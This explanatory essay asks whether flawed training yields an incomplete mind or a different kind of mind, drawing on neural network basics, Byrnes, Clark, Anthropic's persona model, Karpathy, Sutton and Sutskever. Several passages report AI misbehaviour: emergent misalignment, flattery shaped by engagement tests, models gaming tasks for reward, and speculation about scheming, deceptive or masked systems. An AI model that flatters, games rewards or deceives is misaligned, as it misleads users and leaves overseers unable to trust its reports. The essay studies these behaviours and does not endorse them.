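# Does flawed training produce an incomplete intelligence or a different kind of intelligence?

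## What the question asks and how an answer could be tested

People, animals and machines all learn from their environments, which are sometimes poor. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy disagree about what learning in a poor environment produces. Some expect a system that knows less than it should but is otherwise normal, while others expect one that works differently, however much it knows.

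Two children are equally talented, but one grows up in a house without books. The other has many books, all of which sort animals by where they live, so that whales, otters and penguins count as fish. At twelve, the child without books cannot say what a whale is. The other child immediately says that it is a fish, and says the same of a hippopotamus, which none of the books mention, because it spends its day in the river. It seems that the first child merely knows less, while the second has a false idea that spreads to new cases.

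That interpretation could be wrong about both children. An afternoon with a good zoology book might correct the misinformed child's beliefs. The child without books might have made up their own theory of animals in the meantime, or might have passed an age after which reading never comes easily.

### Three places for a flaw

"Flawed learning" can mean a flaw in the learner, the training data, or the objective. The *learner* is the part of a learning system that stays fixed during training. It consists of the system's architecture (how its units are arranged and connected), the rule by which the system updates itself, and its built-in preferences among explanations. The *training data* are everything the learner encounters, including the environment it acts in. The *objective* is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as reward or prediction error.

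Scientists who compare artificial networks with brains use much the same division. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, on image-recognition networks as models of sight, lists objective function, learning rule and architecture as the components that designers specify. *Beyond the reducing valve*, on altered states of consciousness, adds training data as a fourth dimension. The architecture and learning rule both stay fixed during training, so the term "learner" can cover both.

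The division applies less neatly to people. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesised that the brain also optimises cost functions (quantities that learning reduces), and that these functions vary between brain regions and over development. If this is right, a child has many objectives, and some change with age.

Both children in the example have sound brains, and only the books are at fault. People who claim that flawed training leaves a mind merely incomplete usually make the same assumption, treating the learner as sound and blaming the data or the environment. A damaged learner is a separate case because it could misunderstand even excellent books. Some writers think that most of the variation comes from the data anyway. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with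 Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that machine learning systems differ because of their training data and hardly at all because of their paradigm.

In ordinary speech, "environment" can cover both the data a learner gets and the objective it is trained on. For example, a school can supply poor data through dull lessons, or a faulty objective by giving top marks for neat handwriting whatever the answer says. Most people would call either one a bad environment, so someone who says that "only the environment was flawed" may be conceding, without meaning to, that the objective was faulty.

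### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many small units that sit in layers and pass numbers to one another. The units are called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a "weight" is the strength of one connection between units. The weights start out random, as *Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others* explains, so the untrained network does nothing useful. Learning means adjusting the weights towards an objective.

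Taken as a whole, the network is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers together. A *loss function* $L$ measures how far the output lies from the desired answer $y$. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes training as the search for parameters that make such an objective small. With $n$ training examples, the quantity to minimise is usually the average loss:

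$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The standard method is *gradient descent*. The gradient $\nabla J$ is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step the opposite way, then calculates the slopes again:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$$

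The number $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A network that multiplies its input by a single weight $w$ can illustrate this. The right answer is always three times the input, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. If $w$ starts at 1, the network outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error (the loss) is 16. The slope of the loss there is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8, to 1.8. The next step raises it to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

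We can introduce flaws one at a time into the data, the learner and the objective. With no examples at all, $w$ stays at its random starting value of 1. With a misprinted example that pairs 2 with 8, $w$ settles at 4, and the network multiplies every input by 4. The loss still falls to zero, as it would with a correct example, so nothing in the training run reveals the mistake. Both are flaws in the data. A learning rate of 0.3 is a flaw in the learner, because each step overshoots and leaves $w$ further from 3, even though the example is correct. If training increased the size of the output instead of reducing the error, $w$ would grow without limit because of a flaw in the objective.

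The toy model's loss has a single lowest point, so once someone supplies the correct example and removes the misprint, training moves $w$ toward 3 from either 1 or 4, and the misprint has no lasting effect. A large network, by contrast, usually has many settings of its weights that fit the same examples about equally well. Which of them it reaches depends on where it starts and on the learner's *inductive bias*, its preference among explanations that fit the data equally well. Early training can therefore have effects that later training does not remove, but only experiments can show how often this happens.

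A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network has learned the right rule. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes an experiment in which networks perfectly fitted randomly assigned labels, where there was no rule to learn. A network can also rely on a *shortcut*, an accidental regularity that works only while the regularity holds. Researchers therefore set aside *test data*, examples they do not use in training.

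Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained by the same method in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict what comes next in a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge. *Post-training* then shapes its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on chosen examples, such as a large collection of X-ray images for a model that will assist radiologists. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a piece of code runs. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares fine-tuning to teaching a student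 through practice and feedback.

The objective changes between these stages, and so does the meaning of "flawed". If a pretraining corpus is full of false statements, the flaw is in the data, and a model that predicts those statements accurately scores well. If human raters prefer flattering answers to correct ones, the flaw is in the objective of the later stage, and cleaner pretraining text would not remove it.

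### Four senses of "different"

Someone who calls two trained systems different in kind could mean that their *profiles of abilities* differ, that is, that they do well and badly at different tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the profile of current AI systems "jagged" because they succeed on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. Freeborn describes the dilemma this poses for observers, who see successes that seem to require real understanding and failures that seem to rule it out.

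The *pattern of errors* is a finer measure than the total score. Two pupils may each score eight out of ten on a biology quiz, one missing the two hardest questions and the other missing the two about sea mammals. A teacher who looked only at their marks would not know that they needed different lessons.

A network's behaviour depends on its *internal representations*, the patterns of activity by which it encodes an input or a concept. In a network that processes images, early layers may respond to edges and deeper ones to faces. Two systems could give the same answer to every question and still encode the world differently, much as two people can give the same directions when one pictures a map and the other remembers a list of turns.

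A system also has *goals or dispositions*, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. An honest bookkeeper and an embezzler may have the same training in accountancy and make the same arithmetic mistakes, so an accountancy exam would not show which of them is honest.

An intelligence could be different in any combination of these senses, so answering "same" or "different" settles little without specifying which sense is meant. The answer also depends on what the system is compared with. In *speaking with ghosts*, the blogger lnebres quotes an October 2025 post by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, who describes today's language models as ghosts, "a fundamentally different kind of point in the space of possible intelligences". Karpathy is contrasting them with animals, which have different architectures, different experience and quite possibly different objectives. Even if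 he is right, the contrast cannot show that flawed data made the difference. The natural comparison for testing that is the same learner with better training.

### The repair test

An *incomplete* system lacks knowledge or skills but otherwise works like a normally trained one, and becomes normal once it gets what it missed. A *different* system has errors, inner workings or goals that differ from those of a normally trained one, and supplying the missing data does not remove these differences. These definitions suggest a *repair test*, which consists of giving the system the training it missed and checking whether the difference disappears.

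For the two children, the test would be to give both of them good zoology books and later ask them about whales and about animals the books don't cover. If the child who had no books now answers like any other twelve-year-old, the deficit was a gap in knowledge. If the misinformed child can recite the correct entry on whales but still classifies every unfamiliar swimming creature as a fish, that child is still using the old scheme. An investigator has to say in advance which sense of "different" is being tested, because a repair could restore normal scores while leaving unusual representations in place.

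The test can mislead after either a lot of retraining or a little. Enough retraining can turn almost any system into another with the same architecture. At the extreme, an engineer could reset every weight to a random value and train from scratch on good data. The result would be normal, but we would learn nothing about the original system. Limiting the retraining helps but does not solve the problem, because a repair that uses few examples might only teach a system to copy normal answers. In *distillation*, for example, developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A fair test would supply the missing experience rather than answers to copy, then check how the system handles cases that the new training did not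 cover.

Conversely, a mere gap can be hard to fill. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. Park trained a network on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data contained only code numbers for the cities and the answers to the questions, never the coordinates, yet the network learned all seven tasks. Park then trained it on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis, using one kind of question at a time and mixing in some of the old material to prevent forgetting.

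Nothing was wrong with this network's earlier training. It did not include Atlantis, but the new facts were consistent with everything the network had learned. After further training on angles, the network could also use the new cities to a significant degree in the other tasks. After further training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Park suspects that either the network's representations were already fractured or gradient descent failed to trigger the right changes in them. If the second explanation is right, the failure came from how the further training changed the network, and it does not show that the network was a different kind of system.

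A failed repair is stronger evidence when several methods have failed and when the same learner, trained normally, learns the same lessons easily. A successful repair is stronger evidence when it took little extra training and also worked on new cases. Flaws in the objective need extra care, because more data may not help if training still rewards the wrong thing.

There are three main positions on what the test would find. The first is that a sound learner with poor data becomes an incomplete mind of the same kind. This view comes easily to anyone who locates intelligence in the learner. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes does so in *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, where he describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm and the "secret sauce" of human intelligence. The second position is that distorted training can produce a system that works differently,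 makes different errors or has different goals, however capable it looks. The third is that the answer depends on which part of the training was flawed.

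## The view that a sound learner on poor data becomes an incomplete mind of the same kind

Two arguments support this view. According to the *learner argument*, the fixed learner determines what kind of mind a system has, so poor data can only limit what it knows. According to the *data argument*, the data determine the kind of mind, so even a learner quite unlike a brain becomes human-like if it trains on enough human text, and sparse or patchy text only makes the resemblance incomplete. The two arguments conflict over language models, which train on human text but learn quite differently from a brain.

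### The learner argument

1. What kind of mind a system has depends on how it learns and works things out, whatever it happens to know.
2. The fixed learner determines how a system learns and works things out.
3. Poor data do not alter the fixed learner.
4. A sound learner fills its gaps and corrects its mistakes once it meets adequate data.
5. Therefore a sound learner with poor data is an incomplete mind of the same kind, and it becomes normal when it gets what it missed.

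Byrnes illustrates the first premise in the essay where he calls the cortex the "secret sauce" of human intelligence. He imagines a million very fast, scaled-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose training happened to include nothing about cryptocurrency. They might have no answer to a question about it, but after a day of reading and playing with the code, they would know more than any human expert. Byrnes counts them as superintelligent before they start reading, because he sees general intelligence as the ability to figure out what one does not yet know.

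The best support for the second premise is Byrnes's account of brain development in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. He defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random weights and a blank flash drive both fit this definition. Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the whole cortex and the cerebellum. The brainstem and hypothalamus are exceptions that work from birth. In mice, for example, one brainstem circuit detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

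The newborn cortex is still not a blank slate. Byrnes lists what genes can build into the learning parts of the brain: rules for changing connections, rules for producing signals from moment to moment, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as the learning rate, which may change as the animal grows. These all belong to the learner, which lacks content at birth.

He believes this partly because the cortex is so uniform. Its parts handle vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, and a single learning algorithm could do all of these with different settings and inputs. Three-layered and six-layered cortex also blend into each other, which would be strange if they ran unrelated algorithms. Evidence from newborns is harder to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether a baby who sticks out her tongue at an adult is imitating, since babies also do it in response to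 flashing lights and bursts of music.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, proposed a bolder version in 2015. His *universal learning machine* starts with a prior (a ranking of possible programs before any evidence comes in), an initial utility function that scores outcomes, and an algorithm that keeps improving the machine's program. It learns nearly everything else. Cannell contrasts this with *evolved modularity*, the theory that evolution built many specialised mechanisms into the brain. Some of his best evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who in 2000 rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the cortex that normally processes sound. That cortex developed the edge-detecting features typical of visual cortex and supported sight, though not quite as well as the normal area.

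A reader objected that damage to particular brain areas can cause lasting deficits such as face blindness, which is puzzling if one area can take over from another. Cannell replied that people often recover from strokes and injuries by slowly relearning what they lost. Both are right about some patients, so the ferret experiments show that cortex is flexible, but not that any area can replace any other.

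If Cannell's theory is right, even systematic errors may be gaps in learning. He suggests that most cognitive biases, the predictable mistakes in human judgement, show only that people have lacked the time, energy or motivation to learn a better method. A defender of the learner argument could explain the child who classifies hippopotamuses as fish in the same way.

But the theory also undermines the second premise. If people learn almost all of their mental methods, then experience supplies the methods as well as the facts, and bad experience can supply bad methods. Cannell accepts that data determine what a universal learner becomes. It becomes a visual system if trained on images and a game player if trained on Atari games, and it would rely on echolocation in a dolphin's body. Calling all of these the same kind of mind because they share a learner makes the argument true by definition,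 and leaves open whether two such systems make the same errors or have the same goals.

Another of Cannell's readers pointed out that the fourth premise also has a weakness. If a learner adapts to a change in its environment, and is severely punished for having adapted when the environment changes back, it could learn never to adapt again. Its learning algorithm would be intact, but it would have learned from experience to resist the lessons needed to repair it.

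### Potential and realised intelligence

Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, in *Raising AI*, offer a more careful way to state what a learner contributes. *Realised intelligence* is the amount of intelligence that a system exhibits at a given moment, by whatever measure one chooses. *Potential intelligence* is the most that it could ever realise in its lifetime. If $R_u(t)$ is the system's realised intelligence at time $t$ after upbringing $u$, then its potential is

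$$P=\max_{u,\,t} R_u(t)$$

A human baby has high potential intelligence ($P$) and low realised intelligence ($R$), and how much of its potential it realises depends largely on how others raise it. In these terms, poor data widen the gap between $R$ and $P$.

Bieger and colleagues give a small demonstration, which they describe as an illustration and not an experimental study. A simple program learned from rewards to cross a 15-by-15 grid and to solve a small sliding puzzle. The program reached perfect performance in far fewer steps when a tutor chose easy starting positions or gave extra rewards for good moves, but it also got there without a tutor. We would expect this if the learner argument is right, although the tasks were simple and nothing in the program's early experience was misleading.

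The definitions have two limits. First, a system's potential covers its whole life from the start, so a high $P$ does not guarantee that a system with a bad start can still reach it. Second, $R$ is a single quantity, so a bad upbringing can only appear as a lower number, and two systems with the same number may still think quite differently. In an example from the paper, a chess tutor rewards a pupil for capturing pieces. The pupil may pass up a winning move because a longer game offers more captures, and more practice under the same rewards would strengthen the habit. Bieger and colleagues call this danger "teaching the wrong thing". It comes from a flaw in the objective, which the learner argument does not cover.

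### Does the right algorithm need the right environment?

A commenter on Byrnes's "secret sauce" essay questioned him about how much a good learner can do alone. Byrnes had pointed out that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six or so layers do. Some come with computer simulations, which he considers unimpressive toys. He wrote that these theories must be incomplete, because if they were correct and complete, the simulations could do everything the human cortex can do, from seeing to founding billion-dollar companies.

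The commenter argued that a simulation's failure need not count against the theory behind it, because even the correct algorithm for the human brain would do nothing interesting without a good training environment and others to imitate.

Byrnes answered that the existing models are so basic that even their creators know they are incomplete. He was extremely confident that no environment could lead a group of them to invent language, science and technology. He thought that a future programmer with the correct algorithm would have little trouble finding an adequate environment for it. Bright, energetic people with a library or an internet connection teach themselves mathematics or engineering without being forced to study.

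The commenter granted this but thought it missed the point. Self-taught people still learned language and much else by imitating adults, and live among books and tools that other people made. The commenter knew of several brilliant people with little schooling, but none who had been feral children. The commenter added that Byrnes might be right about the toy models, but that his confidence did not come from giving them a real opportunity to learn.

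Byrnes found the objection rather nitpicky but changed his sentence to claim only that someone *could* turn correct and complete theories into simulations with the cortex's abilities. He acknowledged that such a simulation might still fail because of an inadequate environment, faulty code, low speed or badly chosen settings. He also guessed that a minimal environment would probably be enough, given the right learning algorithm and reward function. The young AI would have some existing virtual worlds where it could move around and stack blocks, plus free two-way access to the internet, "especially YouTube". He cited Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy, against the claim that inventing a language takes centuries.

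Byrnes first claimed that if the algorithm is correct, the simulation will do what humans do. On that claim, a failed simulation would mean that the algorithm is wrong. His revised claim also requires the environment and everything else to be adequate, so a failure would mean only that the algorithm is wrong, something else is inadequate, or both. He now needs separate evidence to blame the algorithm.

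He has some grounds for calling the existing theories incomplete, because the modellers themselves regard their models that way. The concession does little to weaken his case about those theories. It matters more for the learner argument, because it makes a good environment necessary for a capable mind. The learner then determines potential intelligence, but what the mind actually becomes also depends on its upbringing.

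Byrnes's minimal environment is also rich in what the commenter thought necessary, since YouTube is an enormous collection of people doing things and explaining how. Byrnes would reply that people do not learn from others as language models do, because someone who does not understand a remark will ask about it and usually won't just repeat it. That may be true, but we can't learn what a sound learner becomes in a poor environment from one that has access to the whole internet.

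Byrnes also limits his claim to capability. He says twice that he is not talking about alignment, which concerns whether a system's goals are ones people would want it to have. In the essay, he expects brain-like AI to be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models are. His argument therefore supports sameness in the ability to learn and solve problems, but not in goals.

### The data argument

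1. A powerful general learner builds a model of whatever shaped its data.
2. A broadly capable AI has to learn mostly from records of human life, the largest store of general knowledge available.
3. Human concepts, interests and feelings shaped those records.
4. Therefore a broadly capable AI will come to think in recognisably human ways, even if its learner is unlike a brain.

The philosopher Andy Clark made this case before today's chatbots existed. Clark (2015), in *You Are What You Eat*, doubted many writers' prediction that machines that learned from huge datasets would become alien intelligences, though he agreed that engineers might find it hard to tell what such machines had learned. A system that studies only astronomical objects or protein folding can stay narrow, but a general one would have to learn from what people post online, including, in his examples, pictures of babies,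 bouncing balls and potatoes that look like the Pope. He concluded that more data of this kind would make machines less alien.

Clark called his diagnosis "tentative and at least a little playful" and raised some difficulties with it. A machine that sees the records of millions of people might model humanity as one complex system and pay less attention to individuals. Emotion may depend on having a body, although he noted that gut feelings and fear have left traces in what people write.

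The first premise needs the most defence. To predict what people write, a system needs some knowledge of people, but knowing about people is different from being like them. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill. Human data could also mislead, for instance if most of it came from advertisements.

### Assistants as characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, develop the idea for today's language models. They accept that language models have very different architectures from brains and that training is quite unlike human learning. But they find AI assistants "shockingly human-like" and attribute this to the training text.

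To predict what someone in a story or a forum argument will say next, a model has to represent that person's beliefs and aims, much as an author does. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate *personas*. Post-training then refines one of them, "the Assistant", whose lines the user reads. On this account, post-training works roughly like gathering evidence about who the Assistant is. If $h$ is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, and a training example pairs the prompt $x$ with the response $y$, then

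$$P(h \mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(y \mid x,h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose the model at first gives equal weight to a patient teacher and a brusque expert. In one training example, the Assistant explains every step of a calculation. If the teacher would answer like this 60% of the time and the expert 10%, the weight on the teacher rises from 50% to about 86%. The Assistant should then become more patient on subjects other than arithmetic too. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples.

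Some of the evidence comes from how assistants describe themselves. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a small vending business, promised to deliver a customer's order itself and claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and red tie. One would expect such statements if the model builds the Assistant from human characters. But they are weak evidence of anything deeper, because articles about diet often use phrases like "our ancestors", and a system could reproduce them without having a stable character.

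Emotive language is somewhat better evidence. Claude models express distress at repeated requests for harmful content and joy after fixing difficult code, and Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward such expressions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and performance seemed to suffer as a result. Human text is therefore a more likely source of this language than reward, although outsiders cannot inspect everything the companies rewarded.

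The evidence from inside the models is stronger because some of it comes from interventions. A sparse autoencoder separates a network's activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable theme. Templeton and colleagues (2024) used one to find features that respond to sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm in human writing. When they strengthened one of these features, the Assistant began to show the corresponding trait. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the network's activity with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing the activity the other way seemed to make models forget that they were AI assistants. The axis already exists before post-training.

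These experiments compare the Assistant with other characters in the same network, and they are good evidence that post-training reuses what the model learned from human text. They don't show whether the network encodes those characters as a human brain would, a question relevant to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that capable networks converge on similar representations. Marks and colleagues warn that post-training may also create new representations that are harder to interpret, in which case researchers would mostly find the reused ones.

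Assistants also make mistakes that few people would make. Marks and colleagues mention models that claimed 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and a small Claude model that answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then corrected itself. They compare the underlying model to an author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have been trying to write a normal person without knowing the real boiling point. In their view, the Assistant's intentions are human-like, but the model's limited abilities keep it from carrying them out. This explanation treats strange errors as gaps in ability. It is plausible for miscounted letters, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour is put down to limited ability. The explanation would be more convincing if such errors disappeared as the models' abilities improved and no equally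 strange ones replaced them.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the model is and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among personas, for example to keep users engaged, even if no persona had that goal.

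The reported observations do not settle the matter. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a base model would. This is evidence against a hidden agent with steady aims. In another test, a simulated user promised to flip a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, about dice, and one that it dislikes, about poisoning a city's water. The model, continuing the user's text rather than the Assistant's, gave "heads", which meant the dice task, a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The base model showed no such preference, so post-training had influenced more than the Assistant's own lines.

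Reward may also produce goals that come from no persona. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play superhuman chess and Go without human examples, so a system can pursue a goal capably without human data. Marks and colleagues did not notice their model becoming less useful during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could.

### Where the two arguments disagree

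The learner argument and the data argument give the same answer when both the learner and the data are human-like, or when neither is. They conflict in the mixed cases:

| System | Prediction from the learner argument | Prediction from the data argument |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like learner with a human upbringing | Human-like | Human-like |
| Brain-like learner on data with little trace of people | Human-like, with large gaps | Unlike a human |
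| Language model trained on human text | Unlike a human | Human-like |
| Language-model learner on data with little trace of people | Unlike a human | Unlike a human |

Language models are the mixed case that we can observe. Byrnes thinks they are the wrong class of algorithm and expects that no amount of data or post-training will let them found and run a large company unaided. He thinks their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, and that this limits them to roughly what humans already know. He doesn't argue for this belief in the essay, and allows that he could be wrong. Clark's reasoning suggests instead that more human text should make a language model more human-like.

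Both views could be partly right, because Byrnes is talking about what a system can work out for itself, whereas Clark and Marks and colleagues are mostly talking about concepts and character. A model could have a familiar personality and still learn in an unfamiliar way. The learners may also differ less than Byrnes thinks. One of his readers, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help to select actions), suspected that the cortex and language models do roughly the same job of building a predictive model of the world, and that the important differences lie in the parts of the brain outside the cortex.

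Under the learner argument, a language model trained on poor data counts as merely incomplete only when compared with the same model after better training. Treating its odd errors as gaps in a *human-like* mind requires the data argument, that human text can give an unfamiliar learner a human character. But if human text can do that, text that misrepresents people can give the learner a different character.

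## The view that different training makes a different kind of intelligence

Even a model trained on an accurate record of human life might not become human-like. Karpathy and two other AI researchers, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, think language models are unlike people because of how they learn. Karpathy mainly emphasises the training objective, while Sutton emphasises the models' lack of goals and of feedback from the world. Sutskever is concerned that they are poor at *generalisation*, which means applying what one has learned to new cases.

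### Ghosts and animals

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) called language models "ghosts" because they are imperfect replicas of people, distilled from human documents. Two months later, in *The space of minds*, he listed the pressures he thinks shaped animals and language models.

| System | Pressure | Result, according to Karpathy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Staying alive in a body, in a dangerous physical world | A continuous sense of self and a drive for self-preservation |
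| Animals | Natural selection | Drives for power, status and reproduction, plus ready-made responses such as fear and disgust |
| Animals | Life among other animals | Much brainpower devoted to alliances, bonds and what others are thinking |
| Animals | Balancing exploration against the use of what they know | Curiosity, play and models of the world |
| Language models | Predicting human text | An ability to imitate any kind of writing in the training data |
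| Language models | Reinforcement learning on sets of problems | A tendency to guess what the task is and collect its reward |
| Language models | Large-scale tests of which version attracts the most daily users | Flattery |
| Language models | Uneven coverage of tasks, where failure never means death | Jagged abilities |

Karpathy also mentions differences in hardware and learning algorithm, and that an animal learns continuously while a model starts from the same fixed weights each time. He considers the objective most important because it "dictates asymptotics", meaning it determines where a system ends up as training continues. Two assistants might have the same architecture and pretraining text, with one rewarded for accuracy and the other for users' approval. At first both would learn to answer clearly, which earns reward either way. With more training, their answers should diverge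 on questions where users dislike the true answer. A better learning algorithm would only bring each assistant closer to its own objective.

This argument depends on the objective staying as it is. Companies chose to test models by how many daily users they attract. They could stop, and flattery might then fade. The contrast over survival also seems too sharp, because evolution prepared animals only for problems their ancestors met. Sutskever gives the example of hunger, which guides people badly where food is abundant. Still, language models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", as Karpathy notes, and that is an odd mistake for a system that writes good essays.

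Karpathy concedes that pretraining does part of the job that evolution did for animals, and he calls it "our crappy evolution". A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. He concludes that evolution supplied most of this skill, because a zebra that began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does, would not get far. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can give a network a useful starting point by training it on internet documents.

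In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to record the strength of every connection in a brain. He argued that evolution seems to supply a method for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed about the DNA but replied that during pretraining a network both picks up facts and develops internal procedures for learning from examples in a prompt. He would like to keep those procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely on it too much. Byrnes's account of the brain suggests another explanation for the zebra, whose brainstem could control its running while its cortex still learns from scratch.

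Karpathy is describing current models, and he leaves open whether they must stay as they are. He concedes that further training could make ghosts more like animals, in which case the two would differ in where training started but would not be fundamentally incompatible. If modest retraining were enough to do this, models would pass the repair test and count as incomplete. He also thinks it quite possible that models will diverge further and remain permanently different but useful, as planes differ from birds. According to one set of notes on his 2026 Sequoia Ascent talk, also titled *Animals vs Ghosts*, he admitted that the framing may be "a little bit of philosophizing".

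### Imitation without a goal

Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models start in the wrong place. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he argued that the models learn what a person would say in a situation, but not what would happen if the models themselves acted. He defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He does not count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction does not change anything in the world.

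Suppose a model gives a visitor directions to a station. The directions are fluent because the model has seen many like them, but the visitor gets lost. This failure does not affect the imitation objective, which measures only how well the model predicts human text. Sutton concludes that imitation provides no standard for judging whether an output is right or wrong. Training the model on more examples of what people said would not supply that standard.

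In reinforcement learning, reward is the standard. It may come late, so Sutton relies on a *value function* $V(s)$, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation $s$. After each step the system calculates

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose that a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece, and raises the estimate to 60%. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end of the game, $\delta$ is 0.1, and this positive value reinforces the capture immediately. Sutton thinks that the same method could bridge the ten years between founding a company and selling it. Karpathy does not find that extension especially compelling.

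Patel pointed out that a model can describe how a user is likely to reply, and may start a maths problem again after making a mistake halfway through. Sutton answered that a model can respond correctly to a question about the future, but an unexpected event does not make it change. His answer is right about the weights of a deployed model, but less convincing about pretraining, where the text includes both sides of conversations and prediction errors do change the weights. At that stage a model can learn how people reply to one another, but not what follows from its own words.

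Sutton's argument is also weaker against models that get reinforcement learning after pretraining. When Patel mentioned a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad, Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

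He also accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but objected that researchers who start there have historically become attached to it and then lost to methods that learn from experience. AlphaZero, for example, learned Go without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started from them. Karpathy doubted that we can learn much from this example, because Go is a simple, closed world. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum. He compared pretraining to the fossil fuels that made a later move to renewable energy possible.

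Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode. The history of Go gives their view some support, but we cannot tell from it whether imitation followed by a lot of experience would leave a lasting difference.

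### Two programming students

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and later founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that they did so well on hard tests and still failed at ordinary work. For example, a user might ask a model to fix a bug, and the model might apologise and introduce a second bug. When the user reported that one, the model might bring back the first.

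Sutskever described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises the techniques. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations on them.

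Patel asked what the casual competitor had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever said that such students have "it", and that he had known one at university. But if the casual competitor was more talented, the comparison does not show that heavy practice harmed the specialist, who might already have been worse at everything after 100 hours. Isolating the effect of training would require comparing two equally talented students who practised differently.

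Sutskever thinks that narrow training tasks and poor generalisation together could explain much of the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness. Developers pretrain on as much text as they can, so they hardly have to choose what to include. For reinforcement learning they do have to choose tasks, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the tests on which they want a new model to look good. A model might cope with narrow training if it generalised well enough to gain broad programming skill from contest practice, or with poor generalisation if its training covered the work it would later do.

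Patel suggested either training on a wider range of tasks or using a method that lets practice on one task improve performance on others. Trying these remedies could help show whether a model is an incomplete intelligence or a different kind. If training on a moderately wider range of tasks made the model competent at tasks outside that range, it had lacked experience. If training on each new task improved performance only on that task, the fault would more likely be in how the model learns.

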